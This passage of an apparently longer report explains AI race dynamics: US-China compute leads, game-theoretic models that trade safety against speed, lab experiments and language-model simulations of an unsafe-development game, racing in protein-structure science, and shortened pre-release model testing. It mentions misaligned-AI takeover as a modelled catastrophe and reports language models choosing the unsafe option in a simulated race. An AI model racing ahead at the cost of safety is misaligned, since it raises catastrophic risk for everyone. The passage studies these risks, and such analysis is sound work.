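A lead that the United States could easily win back in 2027 might thus be almost impossible to win back in 2030. China's own chip factories are unlikely to end the US lead soon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei would make only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, even if it smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China produced. US decisions about chip exports matter more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

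According to Rhodium, Anthropic and its allies hold that the United States can pace its own development only if it also slows China down. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, but the table supports the argument. Even with strict enforcement, the advantage could still fall to 5 to 1 by 2030 if China greatly expanded its chip production. That is a reason to slow down early, while the lead is easier to recover. A reason to wait, according to the AI Futures Project, is that extra time is worth more when models are more advanced and can help with safety research.

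#### The United States loses its lead by accident

A leader can easily misjudge how far ahead it is, since estimates range from about three to nine months. In the example, a country that believes it is six months ahead expects to still be two months ahead after the slowdown. If its real lead was only three months, it ends up one month behind.

A country with 1.9 times the follower's research speed would draw level again in just over a month. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) doubts that a country could recover like this. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that falling behind in self-improving AI is permanent because the country with better AI also improves it faster.

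Whether Brose is right depends on how much a slightly better model speeds up research. If being one month ahead makes the new leader's research 10 percent faster, the country with more computing power still works about 1.7 times as fast as the leader and soon catches up. If being a month ahead doubles the new leader's speed, the other country's advantage in computing power is no longer enough to catch up, and the gap keeps growing. Nothing measured so far suggests that a one-month lead has an effect that large, but it could if AI took over most of the research.

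The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. That requires good intelligence about China's unreleased models and enough time to act. If a training run takes three months, the figure Epoch uses as an example, a country that stops all training and restarts only when its rival catches up will have no new model for another three months. A country with a six-month lead could therefore safely pause completely for only about three months. Pacing leaves a larger margin for error because training continues.

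## How models of an AI race link speed to risk

Since 2013, researchers have built models of AI races that can end in a catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. Patent-race models leave out this danger, which a pause is meant to reduce, and so does measuring a pause only by the months of lead it would lose. In most of the AI race models, competing companies take more risk than they would if they decided together. The models differ on whether knowing what rivals are doing helps, and on whether regulation could make things worse.

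### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and later models often build on it. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

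Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it regards a rival's safe success as being as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that enmity between companies might be low because coming first may bring little advantage and because a disaster may damage the wider economy that all of them care about. High enmity corresponds to premises 1 and 3 of the argument for speed, that the prize is large and that a rival's victory would be bad.

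Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e, but only if the AI is safe, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those make up 1/n of all cases, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain has fallen to the level of the cost, which happens at

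s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams raises the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. A large μ lowers the danger because skimping on safety rarely changes who wins when teams differ widely in skill.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with μ = 1. It shows the probability of disaster.

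| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions heavily, because it has no other way to win. If everyone's capability is public, the danger is greatest when the race is close. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and applies safety s. The runner-up can overtake by applying slightly less safety than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it, or let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to Δ/e to make overtaking unattractive. When two teams are almost level,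 Δ is close to zero and so is safety. Vickers similarly found that rivals in patent races without this danger work hardest when they are level.

Adding teams to the race can reduce the danger. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With μ (the importance of capability) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

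In this model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. A team with extra information therefore learns only how capable its rivals are and cannot check whether they are being careful.

### The value of a month

Gan's model adds time to the problem to show how long companies would wait for safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, they put 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

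The hazard comes from using a powerful model and from training a more powerful one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In the baseline, a year of safety research lowers the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, when progress is fastest.

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as how much one more month of delay lowers H. If V is 8.3 percent and every company waits one more month, H falls by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 73 percent. V is negative if the extra month's exposure adds more to H than its safety research removes.

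#### Why a racing company refuses to wait

At the end of the period, each surviving company has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π. A company's expected payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where r is the monthly discount rate, T is the month in which the company finishes and p is its chance of winning the prize. That chance depends on who finishes earlier. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against any one rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much speed counts in the contest.

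Suppose N companies are level and one of them considers a further month of delay. Its payoff changes in three ways:

- H falls by V/N, because the company's own work causes only one Nth of the total hazard. This raises the payoff by a fraction V/N.
- The money arrives a month later, which costs a fraction r.
- The chance of winning the prize falls by κ(N − 1)/N². This costs a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to own, Π/(Π + NB).

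The company accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the companies wait together. H then falls by the full V, the money still arrives a month later, and nobody's chance of winning changes. The companies therefore gain from the month whenever

V ≥ r

The baseline has three companies (N = 3), a monthly discount rate r of 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A racing company's threshold is the sum of 0.25 percent for discounting, 0.50 percent for the hazard externality and 7.5 percent for business stealing, or about 8.3 percent a month. This is 33 times the 0.25 percent that is enough under a common rule, so a racing company rejects many months of delay that would benefit all three.

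#### What the companies would choose together

The next table shows the outcomes these thresholds produce. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for finishing dates, and Gan reports the other figures.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
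| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

At 0.06 percent of computing power, the common rule is called pacing but is close to a pause. The companies accept it because they earn nothing from customers until the period ends and because Gan's discount rate is only 3 percent a year, so they lose very little by waiting. Investors in a risky company usually expect a much higher return. With a discount rate of 12 percent a year, the threshold under a common rule would rise to 1 percent a month. This falls between the thresholds for the table's second and third rows, 2.75 and 0.75 percent, so the companies would choose a takeoff of between 37 and 55 months, still at least twice as long as the race.

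Gan finds that the contest for the prize causes most of the extra danger, but the share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest then contributes only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the two problems multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

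Requiring more safety research reduces risk much less if speed is not also limited. In the model, if every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the companies would respond by racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4 percent. The racing companies in this case put the remaining 75 percent of their computing power into capability research and leave none for serving customers. A real company needs revenue to pay for its chips, so the model probably exaggerates how hard companies would race. It is still plausible that they would race harder, because safer technology makes hurrying less dangerous.

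### Publishing every finding at once

Like a common rule, open publication could remove the race in this model. If every company published its capability findings immediately and in full, which Gan calls open source in its ideal form, all the companies would work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. If one of three companies does more research, the shared frontier, the hazard and the finishing date each change by a third as much as they would if all three did. Since both sides of the company's comparison shrink equally, it weighs all the danger against the discount rate and accepts another month whenever V is at least r, as under the common rule.

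Gan lists ways real publication would fall short. A company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and research it keeps secret gives it a private reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The only catastrophe in the model is misalignment, so it omits the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with published methods.

In the model, research is also free for the companies and affects them only through the shared frontier. If research cost money, each company might leave the work to the others, as the two firms did in the patent-race example when they split the proceeds equally. Full publication might then make progress slower than the companies would like. Campaigners for a pause might welcome slower progress, but the prospect of it would make companies reluctant to publish.

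### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and chose κ, the size of the contest term, to produce that result. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be if companies race that fast and the danger is that great, but it cannot show that either assumption is true.

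Gan also tries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the figure a group of forecasters gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The racing threshold then falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, which is still about seven times the threshold under a common rule. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

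If the probability of disaster is below about 12 percent, companies would put more than half of their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on the prize, because the danger they take into account would be too small to slow them down. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these are about AI development in general, and a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous. Still, someone who thinks the danger is at the low end has much less reason to attribute the speed to competition.

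Gan's results are more robust in other respects. Removing the contest first still closes about nine tenths of the gap when the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18. But the main conclusion holds only if safety research makes progress during the delay, because V is otherwise negative at every speed.

### More companies, more danger

In Gan's model, a fourth competitor makes the other three race harder, because each company then counts only a quarter of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. With two companies, the threshold for accepting a month of delay is 5.0 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies, the threshold is 8.3 percent and the probability is 75 percent. With four, they are 10.6 percent and 81 percent. A company with no rivals would use the same threshold as a common rule.

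These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own danger, each may respond to a fourth competitor by doing less research. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

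They also find that beyond a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects a net loss from building AGI. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that building AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, but has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −200 to every company. The winner expects 60 − 80 = −20, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it, the company gets none of the benefit and expects −80. If it is sure that a rival will otherwise succeed, it therefore prefers to win. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, says that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

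If the harm from the catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 200, winning would still be better than losing by 60. A shared catastrophe harms a company equally whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect whether the company would rather win or lose. The size matters only if the company's own haste makes the catastrophe more likely. This may be how the heads of AI companies can sincerely warn about the technology and still hurry to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, and argues that fear of being overtaken leads both countries to neglect safety. Its evidence includes large AI laboratories that closed their safety teams, though a company can close a team for other reasons. A RAND model likewise suggests that countries will continue to have incentives to accelerate.

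In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of competitors. Extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous, while a few well-funded companies can spend more on safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few companies. UChicago Harris says the model also supports a cautious public project, which could encourage private companies to be more careful.

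In both models, mergers lower the risk of catastrophe. Neither model includes what customers and citizens would lose if one company controlled the most powerful AI.

### When danger stops a race

The companies in these models choose a speed once and keep to it, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than full-speed development. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face a hazard that can permanently end their profits.

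Suppose, for example, that a firm raises its profits by 40 percent a year by developing AI at full speed, and that its rival lowers them by 30 percent a year by doing the same. Safety research can keep up with development only up to half speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both develop at half speed.

| Hazard above the safe level | What the firms do |
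|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They race, and pacing cannot last |
| 5–20% a year | Either racing or pacing can last |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing can last, but constant racing cannot |

The 5 percent boundary is the extra growth the firms get by racing together. If the hazard is lower than that, both firms prefer the race, although it may still be a problem for people outside the industry. The 20 percent boundary is the growth a firm gives up by dropping to half speed on its own. If the hazard is higher than that, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

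Between the boundaries, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With a hazard of 10 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, keeping to the safe pace together is worth ten years of current profit, compared with 6.7 years for racing together. But both firms race if each is convinced that the other always will. To reach the better outcome, a firm that is ahead must wait for the other to catch up before both continue at the safe pace. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep its lead and take the risk.

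Gan's baseline is far above these boundaries, since a 75 percent probability over 18 months means an average hazard of about 92 percent a year. If safety research can keep up with development at half of full speed, constant racing could last at such a hazard only if a firm's own development multiplied its profits more than sixfold every year. Anthropic's revenue grew almost twelvefold in 2025, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would need such gains indefinitely.

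Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader does, so a leader that slows down can remove all of the danger until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, three companies each create a third of the danger, so two thirds remain when one stops. The Hugging Face incident fits Gan's assumption better, because it depended on how OpenAI tested its models. A danger that appears only when AI reaches some unknown level of capability would fit Fudenberg and Koh's.

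The two models also differ on what happens when safety research improves. In Gan's model, companies use some of the improvement to go faster, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes it easier for firms to keep to the safe pace, because that pace is then closer to full speed and a firm gains less by exceeding it. A safety advance is thus most likely to encourage restraint if companies can tell how fast they can safely go.

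#### Hidden progress

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a model stays secret for a fixed period before its release. A firm can race during that period without its rival knowing. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, it cannot catch up.

In the numerical example, pacing can still work with a delay of up to about eight months if the hazard is 6 percent a year, and more than three years if it is 10 percent. Secrecy does the most harm when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the delay. If the hazard is below the 5 percent boundary, pacing fails no matter how open the firms are.

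*Racing to Ruin* looks at two firms that cannot start again once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival were standing still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a catastrophe occurs.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that if this suspicion is strong enough, the race always ends in catastrophe. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or never. In that case, detecting somewhat faster whether a rival has stopped can make things worse. Each firm loses little by waiting to see what the other does, and if both wait, neither stops, so stopping first is safe only when detection is very fast.

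This partly reconciles Fudenberg and Koh with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information raises the danger. A company hurries when it knows a rival is close behind, but it can slow down when it knows the rival has slowed down too. An outside evaluator could in principle confirm to rivals that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how capable its models are.

### When regulation does harm

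*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives the most developed argument against assuming that every AI race needs rules. In its model, companies must complete a certain number of steps to dominate a field of AI. A company that ignores safety works s times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Companies copy whichever behaviour has been more successful, and some are careful only as long as their rival is.

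If dominance is close and the prize large, the comparison is simple. Two careful companies share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Being careful together is better if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Careful behaviour spreads only at a higher risk. A careful company gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless company gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, three times as much in all. Carefulness therefore wins out only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

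p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is above 78 percent, companies are careful even without rules. Between 33 and 78 percent, they are careless although they would all do better by being careful, so rules help. Below 33 percent, the group as a whole does better when companies are careless, and rules that prevent this do harm. With more companies, rules help over a wider range of risks, because a single careless competitor is enough to beat the careful ones.

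If dominance is a long way off, everyday income matters more than the prize for winning the race. Han and colleagues find that companies may then be too careful, because a company caught ignoring safety loses income. Where the risk is low, less monitoring would leave them better off.

These results depend on how much finishing sooner is worth in each model. Han and colleagues measure the average gain per step, so finishing in half the time counts as twice the gain. In Gan's baseline, finishing a year earlier is worth only about 3 percent more. Racing companies in Gan's model finish 3.8 times as fast as companies under a common rule. That much speed would justify any risk up to 74 percent under Han and colleagues' first condition.

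Their measure suits ordinary products, where a company that finishes early can start on the next one and a setback ruins only one project, but not a catastrophe that rules out any next project. Han and colleagues also tested a setback shared by the companies in the race, and their boundaries for a nearby prize did not change, but this test left out harm to anyone else. When they write that rules do harm, they mean harm to developers. Danger to everyone else could justify rules at a much lower level of risk.

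### Which assumptions matter most

| Model | What creates the danger | Can companies respond to each other? | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's lack of precautions | No | Usually more danger |
| Gan | Every company's research | No | More danger in the cases calculated |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Spending on speed instead of safety | No | More danger |
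| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The leader's distance above the safe level | Yes | Not studied |
| Han and colleagues | Each careless company | Some copy their rival's last move | Rules help in more cases |

The most consistent result across the models is that risk rises with the number of competitors. It holds under very different assumptions about where the danger comes from, which makes it more convincing than any of the percentages the models produce. It is also a problem for governments that want a competitive AI industry for other reasons.

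The models differ more on whether companies could slow down without a regulator. In Gan's model they cannot, because each company sets its research share once and gains by choosing a high one. In Fudenberg and Koh's they sometimes can, because a firm that speeds up provokes its rival into racing too. Real AI companies watch and respond to each other, so Gan's assumption that they choose only once looks too strict. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know exactly how great the danger is and where the safe level lies, and no AI company knows either. If one firm believes the hazard is 3 percent a year and the other believes it is 30 percent, they will not agree that they need to slow down.

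## What experiments and field studies show about racing

Researchers have tested some of the race models' assumptions about rivals' behavior in studies of volunteers, language models, companies and scientists. People do seem to work hardest when a race is close, and scientists who fear that a rival will publish first take less care. There is much less support for another common prediction, that a leader works harder than its followers and so pulls further ahead.

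### Patent races in the laboratory

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, had people play the multi-stage race of Harris and Vickers, whose theory predicts that the leader will do more research than the follower. Leaders invested more than their followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more as they neared the finish, as the theory predicts, but so did players in general, so being close to the finish may have mattered more than being close to the rival.

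*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied a race with several prizes and no fixed end, which is closer to AI development than a race for one patent. In theory, small changes to such a race determine whether the firms keep competing or one settles into the lead and total research falls. Players in the experiment were far less sensitive to these changes, and in most versions of the race one player tended to become an entrenched leader. An earlier report on the experiment, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2006), found that investment was highest when the rivals were close together in the race. It attributed this mostly to players making predictable errors rather than wanting to beat the other person.

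In a more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, some pairs of players started tied and others started with a leader and a follower. Tied players made the most effort, then leaders, then followers, as the theory predicts. Players who started behind were less likely to win.

The experiments disagree about whether leaders invest more than followers. Zizzo's followers kept investing, so an AI company has reason to doubt that a trailing rival will give up. None of these games included any danger, so they did not test whether racing makes people careless.

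### A game about an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a risk that players could choose to take. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Players who chose unsafe development also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever their rival did.

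The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback. A player who always chose unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who did so half the time faced half that risk. A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the game, but only a winner or a tied player could suffer one, so losers kept their earnings however often they had chosen unsafe.

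The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, both players do much better if both stay safe, but either can win the whole prize with a single unsafe choice. At 10 percent, the players face hardly any dilemma, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones.

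From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction, players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60. This may be because a single unsafe choice is nearly as tempting at 90 percent. A player's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between six gambles, also did not predict unsafe play, though they had expected it to.

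The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. For a player who had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. The evidence for this pattern is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the figure drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

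The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Among players who had chosen safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe than those who were ahead, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

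Under the rules, a trailing player also has a simpler reason than fear of falling behind to choose the unsafe option. A player who expects to lose earns 1.4 units more per round by choosing it and faces no setback. An AI developer in second place lacks that protection, because a catastrophe would harm it whoever won. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how careful players would have been without one.

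### The same game with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sets of choices from each model with the choices of the 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
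| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People's play varied much more than that of most models. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, every pattern included games played by people. All of Claude Opus 5's games that they could compare fell into two patterns, both beginning with a safe choice by each side. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, as about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

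The best predictor of the next choice also varied between models. For people and Claude Sonnet 5 it was the rival's last move, for GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but no single factor predicted its choices well, so similar averages can come from very different behaviour.

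It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. Its choices also changed with the story told around the game when one of two letters, P or Q, stood for the safe option, but not when the other did, although a player that understood the game would ignore both the story and the letters.

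In races with three to five AI models, adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play, although most theoretical models predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous. This is weak evidence against the theory because the results differed between AI models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent), but the order reversed when the researchers told it to play a risk-seeking executive. Simulated races like these are better evidence about the chosen model and its instructions than about how companies would behave.

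### Disk drives and drugs

Companies have more at stake than volunteers playing for £2. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied makers of computer disk drives, whose progress is easy to measure. The company whose drives stored data most densely could take many customers from its competitors (*Is AI like disk drives*).

Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more, even after he controlled for technological opportunity and access to money. The pattern was weaker when rivals had less reason to watch each other closely, as among firms that made disk drives for their own computers and in periods with many new entrants. This difference makes rivalry a more likely cause.

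The usual explanation is that leaders do not want to take sales from their own products, while followers have fewer sales to lose. The same could apply to AI, but probably less strongly, because rivals release new models so often that a leader would soon lose those sales anyway.

Disk drives are therefore a counterexample to the idea that a lead tends to grow. They support the view that an AI developer can regain a lost lead, which gives some support to slowing down. But they also suggest that a leader that slows down will have competitors eager to overtake it, which gives some support to accelerating.

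In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson looked for patent races in drug research, using internal data on individual research programmes at ten large pharmaceutical companies. If the companies were racing, each should have changed its spending on a programme in response to its rivals' spending. Cockburn and Henderson found little sign of this once they allowed for events that affected every company, such as a scientific discovery that made a whole field more promising. A company's research also tended to go better when its rivals' research was going well, which suggests that the companies were learning from each other.

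This result is a problem for the theory because patents protect products best in the drug industry, so a patent race should be easiest to find there. It is also a reason to be careful about calling AI development a race, since companies that increase their spending at the same time may be responding to the same opportunity rather than to each other. Many AI developers expanded after ChatGPT showed how large the market was, and they might have done so even without fear of their rivals. However, their leaders say they feel pressure from competitors, and the drug companies of that period worked on timescales of years, while AI developers work on timescales of months.

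### When scientists race to publish

The best evidence that racing makes scientists less careful comes from structural biology, where they work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit their results. Its main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, deposited between 1993 and 2018.

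The archive records the quality of each structure in ways that do not depend on anyone's opinion of its importance. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into one index:

- the resolution of the X-ray data, which resembles the sharpness of a photograph
- how well the finished model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist had set aside as a check
- the share of the protein's building blocks that bend at implausible angles, which usually means an error

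They also needed to know which projects were likely to attract rivals. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared a promising project, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with an unpromising one at the 10th. In about 6 percent of the unpromising projects, a second team had finished the same structure by the time the first published it. For promising projects the figure was nearly 4 percentage points higher. Scientists also finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely results are spread.)

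#### Separating competition from difficulty

Hill and Stein controlled for the size of each protein, a good guide to its difficulty, in case promising proteins are harder to study. The gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth. It also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so it does not just reflect careless scientists choosing popular topics.

Hill and Stein's most convincing comparison is between structural genomics groups and other scientists. The groups are publicly funded teams whose task is to map many kinds of protein. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about coming second. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other scientists hurried. The quality of the groups' work was still about 0.26 standard deviations lower for promising proteins,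 perhaps because these are somewhat harder to map. Subtracting that from the gap among other scientists leaves about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. If the genomics groups also competed a little, the true effect is larger.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. But the group expecting a rival planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks, on an index of six tasks such as repeating the main experiment. A survey of more than 8,000 researchers found broadly similar effects in other sciences. The projects were imaginary, and scientists may not like to admit that they would cut corners, so the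 true drop in care could be larger.

#### What the haste cost

Other scientists later deposited better versions of many structures, which eventually recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. But they usually had to repeat the experiment from the start, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

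*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams who lost a race to publish first were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though they received less attention. Scientists hurry even when the loser keeps much of the reward, and AI companies could also hurry in a market that several of them share.

The comparison with AI has limits. A poor protein structure mainly wastes other scientists' time and money, and others can replace it. Developers can also correct many faults in an AI model after release, but nobody could undo a catastrophe. On the other hand, a company whose product fails in public loses customers, so it may be more careful than a scientist whose errors few people will notice.

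### Testing time before AI releases

The closest equivalent in AI to a biologist's quality checks is the testing a developer does before releasing a model. Companies do not consistently report how long this testing lasts, so the evidence is limited to a few cases, mostly from spring 2025.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the tests, blamed pressure to keep ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

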